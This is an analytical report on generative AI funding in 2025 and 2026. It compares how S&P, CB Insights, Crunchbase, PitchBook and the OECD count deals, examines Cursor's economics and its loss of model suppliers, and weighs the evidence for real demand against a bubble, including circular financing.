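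Funding for companies that do not build foundation models peaked in the second quarter. In July, Struta put that quarter at a record $2.4 billion. By October, the third quarter's $2.72 billion ranked second to it, so S&P must have raised its earlier figure. The first quarter can't have exceeded $2.72 billion either, which means the second brought in at least $3.3 billion. Funding for these companies fell by at least 18% in the third quarter, while funding for the whole category rose from about $11 billion to nearly $19 billion.

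The larger increase had come at the end of 2024. Fierce Network reported Struta's estimate that application funding, excluding the unusually large foundation model deals, had nearly doubled from one three-quarter period to the next. The article says valuations rose from $1–1.5 billion to $2–2.5 billion, but those amounts look more like quarterly funding totals.

### Running on another company's model

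During the early GenAI boom, people called companies that do not build foundation models "AI wrappers", and many thought that labs and hyperscalers would easily outcompete them. A coding assistant is one example of a wrapper. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, the software gathers the relevant files, adds instructions and sends everything to a model running on the computers of the model's supplier. The model returns a proposed change, which the programmer can accept or reject. The supplier typically charges by the amount of text the model receives and produces.

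Struta noted that several successful wrappers switch between models depending on how complex the customer's prompt is. If a strong model costs 10 cents per request and a weak one costs 1 cent, for example, using the weak model for 80% of requests cuts the average cost from 10 cents to 2.8 cents. Some wrappers also adapt open models, which anyone can download, into models of their own. Others choose niche markets that interest larger competitors less.

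An app maker can rent its models, so it can start selling without paying for a large training run. Struta said in S&P's July 2025 webinar that many of these businesses were "not capital-intensive" and didn't need multibillion-dollar funding rounds, and gave Cursor and its competitor Windsurf as examples.

The distinction between app makers and model developers is blurry, though. Struta classifies Perplexity, an AI search company, as a wrapper, while S&P Global gives it as an example of a "foundation lab". Reclassifying a few similar companies would noticeably change the $8.77 billion figure.

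### Coding

Text tools still received the most money in 2025, but funding for coding tools was growing. Struta described coding as one of the main uses where businesses were seeing results.

Anysphere stood out among the app makers, with its valuation rising from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025, according to S&P Global. In June it raised $900 million at a valuation of $9.9 billion, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. That was equal to a tenth of the funding S&P counted for app makers in nine months. Accel and Coatue led a $2.3 billion round in November, which Google and NVIDIA joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025). Together the two rounds probably made up about a quarter of app makers' funding for the year. Funding was concentrated among app makers too, though much less than among the labs.

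Anysphere's sales grew even faster than its valuation. Struta put its annual recurring revenue, meaning subscription income scaled up to a year, at $300 million in July. In November, Cursor's *Past, Present, and Future* announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion. TechBriefly (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported $2 billion by early March, about 60% of it from large corporate buyers. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, put the figure at about $4 billion by mid-2026. By then, SpaceX was buying Anysphere for $60 billion in SpaceX shares.

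| Date | Price put on Anysphere | Annualised revenue | Price divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | $9.9 billion | $300 million | 33 |
| November 2025 | $29.3 billion | just over $1 billion | about 29 |
| June 2026 | $60 billion | about $4 billion | about 15 |

Anthropic's September 2025 valuation was about 26 times its October revenue run rate, so investors were paying slightly more for a dollar of Cursor's revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's. SpaceX got a much lower price per dollar of revenue than the November investors did.

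Other coding companies raised less. Cognition raised $400 million in the third quarter of 2025 at a post-money valuation of $10.2 billion. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, led the round, in which investors bought about 4% of the company. Struta also named Lovable among the fast-advancing coding companies. Lovable's product lets people who aren't programmers create working software by describing it in ordinary language. S&P's research arm, 451 Research, expected this "vibe-coding" to help coding revenue grow by 53.4% a year through 2029, faster than revenue from any other use of GenAI.

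#### What Cursor's revenue cost

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after a company pays the direct costs of serving its customers. Cursor's was minus 23% in the quarter ending January 2026, according to The Information, so it spent about $1.23 to serve customers for every dollar they paid. The Information reported that the margin had recently turned positive, although Sacra still put it at about minus 20% in its account of the SpaceX deal. The Information also cited Cursor as a startup that books part of the cost of running models as marketing, which raises the gross margin without changing the overall loss. If the minus 23% leaves out those costs, the true margin was lower.

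The losses came mainly from individual programmers. Some used their subscriptions so heavily that Cursor ran up large bills with Anthropic, according to Newcomer, a newsletter on venture capital. Corporate plans had much better margins because they charge partly by use. Newcomer reported that Cursor's overall gross margin was negative, but that Anysphere was spending its cash slowly and its finances showed no obvious warning signs.

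Anthropic, which supplied many of the models, also sells Claude Code, a rival to Cursor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* relays a Forbes report on Anthropic's subsidy for it. An internal analysis at Cursor suggested that a customer on Claude Code's $200-a-month plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025, and another person put the current figure at about $5,000. These are estimates for the heaviest use, and the earlier one comes from a competitor, so the average subsidy was surely smaller. But an app maker that pays its supplier for each request will struggle to match even a modest subsidy by that supplier. TechBriefly reported that individual developers had been leaving Cursor for Claude Code, while corporate customers tended to stay.

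#### When a supplier withdraws

A supplier can also stop selling. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after news that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The purchase later fell through.

Cursor had the same problem a year later. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, in August 2026 (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Reuters). On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12, and would not provide it with future models. OpenAI said it was doing so because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also sells a competing coding agent, Codex, and the market research firm IDC (2026) wrote that the withdrawal "turns model access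 into a competitive instrument".

The same episode shows why switching is valuable, since Cursor could lose a major supplier and keep selling its product, which a company tied to a single model could not have done. Within hours, Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC noted that developers could still use OpenAI's models through Cursor with their own accounts.

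Cursor had also been building its own models. By November 2025 it said that they generated more code than almost any others. Amplifying, which tracks coding tools, reports that Cursor started from open models by the Chinese lab Moonshot and describes the May 2026 version as more than 85% its own work. According to Sacra, Cursor had declared a state of emergency to prioritize training its own model, and the SpaceX deal gave it access to xAI's huge stock of chips.

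This weakens the argument that app makers need little capital. Four months after Struta named Cursor as a business that didn't need a multibillion-dollar round, its maker, Anysphere, raised $2.3 billion and said it would invest the money in research. An app maker can probably keep its costs low as long as its suppliers stay out of its market, but they entered the coding market because it is so valuable.

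### Healthcare, text, images and audio

Healthcare companies raised more than $6.7 billion in 254 deals from 2023 to the autumn of 2025, according to Struta. The average deal was about $26 million, much smaller than the coding rounds. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including drug discovery, so they can't be compared with the $8.77 billion. Struta found no clear winners in the sector and compared drug discovery companies to biotechnology startups, many of which fail early.

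Abridge, which makes conversational tools for medical professionals, had one of the larger GenAI rounds in the second quarter of 2025. Advika Jalan of MMC Ventures told Struta that healthcare providers were keen to try AI on administrative work such as billing, but less open to trying it on clinical tasks like wound care and giving medication. Foundation model developers have also started to take an interest in this market, and S&P Global notes that OpenAI bought the health data startup Torch.

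Perplexity, a text tool, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2025. S&P Global counted 62 investors in the company and nine fundraisings since 2024. Grammarly and Runway, which provides tools for creating video and images, both raised large rounds in the second quarter. Synthesia raised $179.9 million in the first quarter and had also reached $100 million in recurring revenue, according to Struta. Instabase raised $100 million in the same quarter. Audio grew fastest in 2026, and James singles out large investments in Eleven Labs, which generates speech, and Suno, which generates music.

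### The front-runners of early 2024

In February 2026, S&P Global described a split market in which a few labs raised enormous rounds while early-stage investors backed specialists in fields such as law, healthcare and coding. It said a "middle class" of companies that had raised money during the excitement of 2024 now found it hard to raise more. S&P Global expected many of them to merge or sell themselves to larger companies that wanted their staff.

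S&P Global revisited 14 companies it had listed as GenAI front-runners two years earlier, comparing their valuations in February 2024 with those in 2026. Nine had stalled, and newer companies had overtaken them. Most of the 14 had raised no money since or had changed strategy after failing to keep up with the leading labs. Of the ten best-funded GenAI startups at the beginning of 2024, three had gone bankrupt, lost their key staff to a larger company or been greatly diminished. One of the troubled companies, Stability AI, seemed to be recovering.

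The check is weak evidence about app makers, because most of the 14 were model developers. If anything, it suggests that the companies in the worst position in 2024 were those training foundation models without OpenAI's or Anthropic's access to money. Valuation is also a crude measure, as S&P Global acknowledges. A private company normally gets a new valuation only when it raises money, so a business that earns enough to stop fundraising looks as stalled as one that investors have abandoned. And a list of the most highly valued startups at the height of a boom will include some that were already overvalued.

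Anysphere and Cognition don't fit S&P Global's description of a split market very well either, because they are specialists that raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars at valuations above $10 billion. S&P Global also wrote that capital was shifting from general-purpose models towards applied products, and gave Anysphere as its main example. Struta's totals show the opposite for the first nine months of 2025, when the app makers' share fell from 21% to 12%. The app makers raised more money than before, but the labs' funding grew much faster.

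### High prices and customer turnover

Investors had doubts about these companies even as they funded them. Ashish Patel of the investment bank Houlihan Lokey told Struta in October 2025 that investors were becoming "more discerning" and asking whether companies were building anything durable. Venture firms also had to check whether a startup had any real AI capability of its own.

Jalan, who had complained about soaring valuations, also worried about churn, the rate at which customers leave. She said that some startups reported their recurring revenue correctly but that churn could be "extremely high". If a company with $100 million of recurring revenue loses 5% of its existing subscriptions every month, only $54 million of the original amount remains after a year, and the company needs $46 million in new business to get back to $100 million. While sales are growing quickly, revenue from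 new customers hides these losses. AI apps are especially prone to churn because a competitor can often offer the same underlying model.

Cursor's history only partly supports Jalan's warning. It lost individual developers to Claude Code, but its revenue kept doubling because it replaced them with companies that paid more and stayed longer.

### Funding in 2026

In March 2026, Reynolds and Struta reported in *GenAI Foundation Model Funding Records and Data Center Power Debates* that venture firms could no longer afford to join the labs' largest rounds and were instead investing in applications and infrastructure, particularly code generation. In July, however, James described funding outside foundation models as only "stable", with investors cautious because the dominant companies were releasing competing products in many industries.

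James gives no dollar amount. In the second quarter of 2026, companies in the applications category raised about $70 billion in 18 deals, $65 billion of which went to Anthropic. App makers therefore raised at most about $5 billion, or 7% of the total, and some of that must have gone to smaller model developers. If "stable" means the pace of the third quarter of 2025, app makers raised about $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 2.5% of the category's $217.7 billion.

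Anysphere was raising $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion when SpaceX announced its option to buy the company, according to Quartz (2026). That round would have added to the total that app makers raised in 2026. The $60 billion sale doesn't, because SpaceX paid Anysphere's shareholders in its own stock to acquire the company, which isn't a funding round.

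## Why do other counts of 2025 AI funding differ?

Other published totals for AI funding in 2025 range from $150 billion to about $270 billion, far above S&P's $95 billion. They differ mainly because S&P counts only generative AI, while most data firms count every startup that depends on AI, including makers of robots, drones and chips. Publishers also differ on which countries, loans and unpaid commitments to include, and on when they stop counting.

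The largest total, about $270 billion, comes from PitchBook, which counted $512 billion of venture deals worldwide and put AI's share at 52.7%, according to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*. PitchBook's *Venture Monitor* (2026), produced with the American venture capital trade association NVCA, covers only the United States. *Silicon Valley AI Startups Raised $150Bn in 2025* (Ranasinghe, 2026) reports the Financial Times's figure of $150 billion, which is also based on PitchBook's data.

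CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) puts 2025 AI funding at $225.8 billion. Crunchbase first counted $202 billion and later $211 billion. The later figure appears in *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026), the conference organiser HumanX's announcement of its joint report with Crunchbase. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses data from the firm Preqin.

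| Publisher | 2025 total | Growth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, GenAI applications | over $95 billion | about 2.6 times 2024 | GenAI companies, including frontier labs |
| S&P, all AI | over $200 billion | not given | AI companies of every sort |
| Crunchbase | $211 billion, earlier $202 billion | up 85% on 2024 | AI companies worldwide |
| CB Insights | $225.8 billion | up 97% on 2024 | AI companies worldwide, without loans |
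| PitchBook | about $270 billion | not given | AI companies worldwide |
| PitchBook-NVCA | $222.1 billion | up 105% on 2024 | AI companies in the United States |
| Financial Times, from PitchBook | $150 billion | up 63% on 2021 | The largest private US companies |
| OECD, from Preqin | $258.7 billion | up 109% on 2023 | AI companies worldwide |

### What counts as an AI company

The total depends heavily on which companies are counted, even within S&P's own figures. S&P counted about $130 billion for GenAI applications and infrastructure together, and over $200 billion, half of all technology funding, for AI companies of every sort. At least $70 billion therefore went to AI companies outside the two GenAI categories.

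The other trackers give some idea of who those companies are. CB Insights' list of AI companies with the year's top robotics rounds includes Anduril and Helsing, which make military technology, and Figure, which makes humanoid robots. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Rebound in Past Year Driven by AI and Mega-Rounds* lists the data centre company Aligned among the six AI companies that raised the most in CB Insights' data. In Crunchbase's count, infrastructure received 19% of the money, AI software for health and security 15%, and robotics and similar technology 11%.

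Counts of AI funding can define an AI company very loosely. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026), which uses PitchBook's data, lists Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, among AI-focused companies with billion-dollar rounds. The OECD identifies AI companies partly through an automated keyword search of business descriptions, so a company that mentions AI prominently could qualify without being mainly an AI business.

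Sources also define "generative AI" differently. The OECD reports $35.3 billion for generative AI in 2025, little more than a third of S&P's figure. Preqin puts model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI under "IT infrastructure and hosting", a category that also includes companies like Databricks and received $109.3 billion. S&P counts those developers as application companies and Databricks as infrastructure.

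The consulting firm Bain reports in its *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) that AI received just over a quarter of global venture funding in 2025, about half the share PitchBook reports. The two firms nearly agree on the size of the whole market, at least for the fourth quarter, when Bain counted about $141 billion and PitchBook $138 billion, so Bain probably defines AI companies more narrowly.

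### Region, loans and corporate stakes

PitchBook-NVCA counted $222.1 billion in AI funding in the United States alone, nearly as much as the $225.8 billion CB Insights counted worldwide. The United States received about 82% of AI funding by PitchBook's count, 79% by Crunchbase's and 75% by the OECD's. AI companies in Asia received about $13 billion by PitchBook's count, only 17% of the region's venture funding.

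The Financial Times figure is narrower still, because it leaves out smaller American companies as well as foreign ones. Ranasinghe also writes that the top four deals were more than 30% of total deal value. Those deals, for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Scale AI, total about $78 billion. That is more than half of $150 billion, so the percentage must refer to a larger total. It would fit all US venture funding in the first nine months of 2025, which was about $248 billion in PitchBook-NVCA's data.

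The counts differ in which loans they include, which affects xAI's total most. CB Insights excludes all debt except convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. PitchBook-NVCA excludes pure loans but includes rounds that combine loans and shares. Ranasinghe's list, which uses PitchBook data, therefore counts xAI's July deal at the full $10 billion, while CB Insights' figures imply $5.3 billion.

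S&P and CB Insights both count direct investments by corporations, so Meta's $14.8 billion stake in Scale AI makes up 6.6% of CB Insights' AI total. S&P's $95 billion doesn't include the stake, which S&P classed as infrastructure.

Totals for corporate investment can include money from other investors. KPMG reports $286.9 billion of corporate venture investment worldwide in 2025, but that is the full value of every round in which a corporate investor took part. If a chipmaker puts $50 million into a $2 billion round, the total includes the whole $2 billion.

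### Payment dates and later revisions

CB Insights says it counts only money that companies have received and dates each instalment to the quarter when it arrives. Struta put OpenAI's whole $40 billion round in the first quarter of 2025, while CB Insights lists $22.5 billion of it in the fourth quarter. KPMG's text puts the whole round in the third quarter, which may be a mistake, since PitchBook-NVCA's US total was highest in the first quarter.

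CB Insights seems to have changed how it counted the OpenAI round during the year. According to freewritings.law's *AI investment reaches all time highs* (2025), CB Insights originally counted $116.1 billion of AI funding for the first half of 2025, but its January 2026 report shows $90.9 billion for the same period. The first-quarter figure fell from $68.8 billion to $41.1 billion, while the second-quarter figure rose slightly. CB Insights probably counted the whole round in the first quarter, then moved the unpaid instalments to later quarters. This affects the quarterly figures but not the annual total, because OpenAI received all the money before the end of December.

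Later revisions affect annual growth. CB Insights' January report showed venture funding in all industries rising 47%, from $319.6 billion in 2024 to $469.3 billion in 2025. The next quarter's edition of its *State of Venture* (2026) raised the 2024 total to $342.8 billion but the 2025 total only to $470.2 billion, which cuts the growth to 37%. S&P's multiple for GenAI also shrank when its 2024 total was revised upward.

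Totals can also fall between reports. In January, PitchBook-NVCA put US venture funding for 2025 at $339.4 billion, but NVCA (2026) gives $320 billion in its yearbook. AI's share is still 65.4%, which implies about $209 billion for American AI companies, $13 billion less than the January figures implied.

### The $15 billion between CB Insights and Crunchbase

CB Insights reports that OpenAI raised $41 billion in 2025 and Anthropic raised $32.5 billion, a total of $73.5 billion. Crunchbase's total for the two companies is $58.5 billion, according to TechBriefly. The $15 billion gap equals the maximum that Microsoft and NVIDIA agreed in November to invest in Anthropic.

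Crunchbase almost certainly left that commitment out, because OpenAI's $41 billion and the $17.5 billion from Anthropic's three completed rounds account for its full $58.5 billion figure. That figure comes without a list of deals, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

Under its own rules, CB Insights should probably have left out most of the commitment too. Its method note says that round sizes reflect "what has closed, not what is intended" and exclude money that depends on future milestones. Yet it lists the deal as a $15 billion round completed on November 18, the day of the announcement. CB Insights accepts press releases as verification, which may explain the entry. PitchBook-NVCA and KPMG also count the full amount.

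Without the $15 billion Anthropic commitment, CB Insights' total for all AI companies would be $210.8 billion, almost identical to Crunchbase's $211 billion. The two firms also agree on about $114 billion for 2024. Some of this agreement must be luck, because they divide the money differently. Crunchbase counts $87 billion for foundation model companies. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2026) counts $93.1 billion for developers of large language models, or about $78 billion without the Anthropic commitment. Crunchbase puts about $9 billion more into its category for labs and correspondingly less into everything else.

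### Do the largest labs fit inside S&P's total?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised $86.3 billion in CB Insights' data. If S&P had counted the same amounts, only about $9 billion of its total would be left for all other GenAI application companies worldwide. App makers had already raised $8.77 billion by September, according to Struta, and Mistral's round and Anysphere's November round add more than $4 billion. The young model developers Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI raised $2 billion each. These amounts bring the total to about $105 billion, so S&P must have left out some of this funding.

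S&P's nine-month total seems to be missing a few billion dollars, but most of the gap is probably in the fourth quarter. S&P's data imply a little over $21 billion for that quarter. In CB Insights' lists of the quarter's largest deals, those for companies that could plausibly count as GenAI add up to far more, even without OpenAI's instalment.

| Fourth-quarter deals in CB Insights' lists | Amount |
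|---|---|
| Anthropic, from Microsoft and NVIDIA | $15.0 billion |
| xAI | $7.5 billion |
| Project Prometheus | $6.2 billion |
| Anysphere | $2.3 billion |
| Reflection AI | $2.0 billion |
| Luma AI, Moonshot, Lovable, Black Forest Labs, MainFunc and Suno | about $2.6 billion |
| Total | about $35.6 billion |

S&P most likely left out xAI and Project Prometheus, a new company co-founded by Jeff Bezos that is developing AI for manufacturing. Without them the list comes to $21.9 billion, very close to S&P's figure. S&P may not regard Project Prometheus as a generative AI company. CB Insights dates the xAI deal to October 2025, but the amount matches the share portion of xAI's January 2026 round, so the October entry could be an early report of that round, which S&P counted in January.

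The figures could also fit if Anthropic's $15 billion were left out instead. That would bring the list to $20.6 billion, and a few smaller rounds could make up the difference. Winslow names the Anthropic deal among the quarter's contributions, which suggests it was counted, but the same passage wrongly includes OpenAI's round.

Adding xAI's $7.5 billion and Project Prometheus's $6.2 billion to S&P's $95 billion gives about $109 billion, the same as the possible revised total that S&P Global implied in July 2026. The match may be a coincidence, because if S&P still counted xAI's round in January 2026, the extra money would have had to come from elsewhere.

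### Where the counts agree

Every tracker that gives a comparable history shows 2025 as a record year for AI funding, but by very different margins. CB Insights' total is nearly double its previous peak of $114.9 billion in 2021. The OECD's total is less than 1% above its 2021 figure of $257.3 billion, so in its data the boom is mostly a recovery from a deep slump.

The trackers also agree that a small number of deals accounted for most of the money. Mega-rounds made up 73% of AI funding in the OECD's data, 77% in Crunchbase's and 79% in CB Insights'. The typical deal was much smaller. The OECD puts the median at $5 million, while PitchBook-NVCA puts the American median at $5.9 million and the American average at $56.9 million.

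Crunchbase's figures support "nearly tripled" as a description of funding for the labs. Its total for foundation model companies rose 180%, to 2.8 times the 2024 level, apparently without the disputed $15 billion from Microsoft and NVIDIA. S&P's figures show a similar rise when app makers are excluded. Model developers raised about $29.5 billion in 2024 and probably $80 billion to $83 billion in 2025, which is 2.7 to 2.8 times as much. But S&P's total includes the $15 billion, and without it the multiple falls to about 2.2 or 2.3.

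S&P's $95 billion is the best of these figures for generative AI as a whole, including both labs and app makers. Crunchbase has a better figure for the labs alone ($87 billion) and the safest worldwide total for AI of every kind ($211 billion), because both probably exclude the unpaid commitment to Anthropic. CB Insights is more useful for tracking when companies received money, if the reader subtracts the Anthropic deal from its fourth-quarter total. PitchBook-NVCA has the most detail on the United States, and the OECD is the best source for comparing countries. The Financial Times figure is useful mainly for showing how much cash the biggest American startups had raised in case of a downturn.

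## Does the record show real demand or a bubble?

Demand for generative AI was real in 2025 and has grown very quickly since, mostly among businesses. The better argument for a bubble is that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered more computing than their current revenue could pay for, and some of their suppliers are helping to finance it. The funding record can't show whether there is a bubble, because investors spend heavily both when an industry is about to earn a lot and when they wrongly believe it is.

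### How many people use GenAI

Winslow supported the claim of strong demand with surveys in which 46% of US adults reported using a GenAI tool. The number comes from S&P Global's *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025), which covers only adults who use the internet, so the share of all adults was slightly lower. Use among internet adults rose from 24% in March 2024 to 33% that September and 46% in September 2025. With 2,500 respondents in each survey and a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points, chance can't explain the increase. Nearly three quarters of users had tried ChatGPT, and about seven in ten ChatGPT users had a four-year degree.

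Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result for US adults as a whole. It puts the share who use chatbots at 49% in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The real increase may be larger than 16 points because Pew changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include people who tried one once and gave up. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use one.

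Winslow also mentioned projections that use could approach 100% "over time", but they have no date, so no survey could disprove them. Growth slowed in S&P's own data, from 1.5 points a month in mid-2024 to 1.1 over the following year. At the slower pace, about 55% of US internet adults would use GenAI by June 2026, and all of them would by late 2029. In June 2026, S&P Global (2026) put the US at just under half, although most consumers in its Asia-Pacific surveys used the tools. If the US figure came from a new survey rather than the September 2025 one, growth had nearly stopped.

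Use could still approach 100% if companies build GenAI into search engines and phone apps that everybody already has. But that would be weak evidence of demand, because people would be using it without having chosen it. The surveys also don't show how many users pay. In February 2026, S&P Global called user counts a "shallow" indicator because they had not consistently led to profits or higher prices.

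Businesses are more likely to pay. In November 2025, S&P Global (2025) reported that 61% of large companies and 53% of small and medium-sized ones were using or testing AI. The large companies planned to spend an average of 26% of their technology budgets on it over the next year. Plans often change, so the labs' revenue is better evidence of demand.

### What customers pay the labs

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $7 billion in October 2025, and the company expected to triple it to about $21 billion in 2026. According to James, it had reached $44 billion by mid-May 2026, more than six times the October figure.

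Anthropic's prospectus confirms this run rate, which one good month could have inflated. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers each worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. In the second quarter, it earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, up from roughly 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

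| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $10.9 billion |

Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from a $72.4 billion accounting charge, which arose because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The business itself generated $3.9 billion in cash.

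Sceptics can reasonably question this demand because some of Anthropic's customers are startups that pay with investors' money. Cursor was losing money on serving its own customers in early 2026, so its investors were covering part of what it paid for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors. The marketplaces mainly connect Anthropic with other businesses, so this doesn't make the sales circular.

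Spending is also uneven within companies. James reports that some well-known technology firms used up their annual AI budgets early, but that a small fraction of users did most of the spending and the median employee spent little. James sees this as room to grow, but it also means the labs' revenue could fall sharply if companies set limits for a few heavy users.

OpenAI's finances are weaker. Its president, Greg Brockman, put third-quarter 2026 revenue at about $10 billion, according to Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. Business customers provided more than half of that revenue. OpenAI told investors that revenue had grown nearly 50% from the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion.

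In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Blake gives a revised figure of $50 billion and attributes the change partly to different accounting. The lower figure is much more plausible. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together. That averages $2.1 billion a month, less than it was earning per month in the spring.

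OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly results were running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, so revenue from customers covered slightly less than half of OpenAI's costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far off from profitability".

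### How circular financing works

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure services. Microsoft records its stake in Anthropic as an asset, so the investment does not reduce its profit, and it records Anthropic's Azure payments as revenue. Up to $5 billion of Microsoft's sales to Anthropic can therefore be paid for with Microsoft's own investment.

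Even with NVIDIA's share of the deal, at least half of the Azure bill is left for Anthropic's customers and other investors to cover.

Circular financing is misleading when the sales exist only because of the investment. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 million in a startup, which spends it all on chips. The chipmaker reports $10 million in new sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the startup instead uses the chips to provide a service that customers pay $15 million a year for, the chip sale reflects real demand, and the startup could probably have raised the money elsewhere.

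By that standard, Anthropic's recent purchases look fairly sound, because its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI, which still depends on investors for about half of its spending.

Struta noted that these deals had reminded people of the dot-com boom, when equipment makers such as Cisco used vendor financing, or lending customers the money to buy the lender's products. If such a customer fails, the seller loses both the loan and the future orders. When a supplier buys shares in a customer instead, the customer has nothing to repay, but the supplier still loses both its investment and the future orders if the customer fails.

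Some AI deals are also loans. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's rent for chips from Broadcom. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, so a $1 billion debt would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years. Anthropic can get chips now without using its cash, but Broadcom gets paid only if Anthropic has the money later.

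Outsiders have trouble tracing these connections. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' official filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, only four of which both sides named.

### What became of NVIDIA's $100 billion

NVIDIA's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI would have been the largest example of circular financing, but the companies signed only a letter of intent. In early 2026, NVIDIA took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

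NVIDIA then began to support OpenAI with guarantees. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a deal for a huge data centre campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders are wary of a project that depends on its rent. NVIDIA therefore promised to cover some of OpenAI's obligations for the land, power and buildings if OpenAI defaults. In return, the campus will use only NVIDIA's computing hardware.

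NVIDIA had originally discussed guaranteeing $250 billion of financing, but cut the amount to less than $120 billion after its own investors objected, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*. The final limit was $105 billion. The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* cites an analyst's observation that reports of the guarantees had doubled the cost of insuring NVIDIA's debt. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of it rose from about $40,000 to a still low $82,000.

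NVIDIA had made no payments under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That isn't very reassuring, because NVIDIA expects the first of the Ohio guarantees to take effect only in its 2029 fiscal year, as Jon Peddie Research reports. Funding totals like S&P's also exclude this kind of support, since a guarantee gives OpenAI no cash.

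NVIDIA's accounts suggest that circular deals explain only part of its growth. In the six months to July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and had revenue of $177.8 billion. Even if every dollar of those investments had come back as chip sales, NVIDIA's other sales would still have grown by about half in a year. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, since not all of the companies are customers. EconoTimes reports that NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimates that the major frontier labs will provide about 15% of its data centre revenue in 2026, though this may leave out chips that cloud companies buy and rent to the labs.

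Customers have been taking longer to pay NVIDIA. Tunguz, a venture investor, calculated that the average delay rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter after barely changing for two years. He read this as a sign that NVIDIA was increasingly financing its customers. Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for certain customers with investment-grade ratings. If so, the slow payers don't include OpenAI, and the delay is weak evidence about whether the labs can pay.

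Circular financing would inflate chip sales, so NVIDIA's results for that quarter can't refute the objection on their own, though Estrada (2026) called them the toughest rebuttal yet to bubble sceptics. NVIDIA said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that cloud providers were using all of its computing capacity. This is somewhat better evidence, because a bubble built on unwanted chips would leave many of them idle, but chips can also be in use serving free users or training unprofitable models.

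### The MIT study of failed pilots

Struta also cited a 2025 MIT report as showing that 95% of GenAI pilots fail to deliver any value. If businesses get nothing from the technology, they will eventually stop paying for it, even if sales are growing fast now.

The report, *The GenAI Divide*, came from Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a specialised AI tool as successful only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profits.

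This sample is small, and people who attend industry conferences may not be typical. The measure also depends on what managers noticed and were willing to tell the researchers. A company can also save its employees time without its profits changing for a while.

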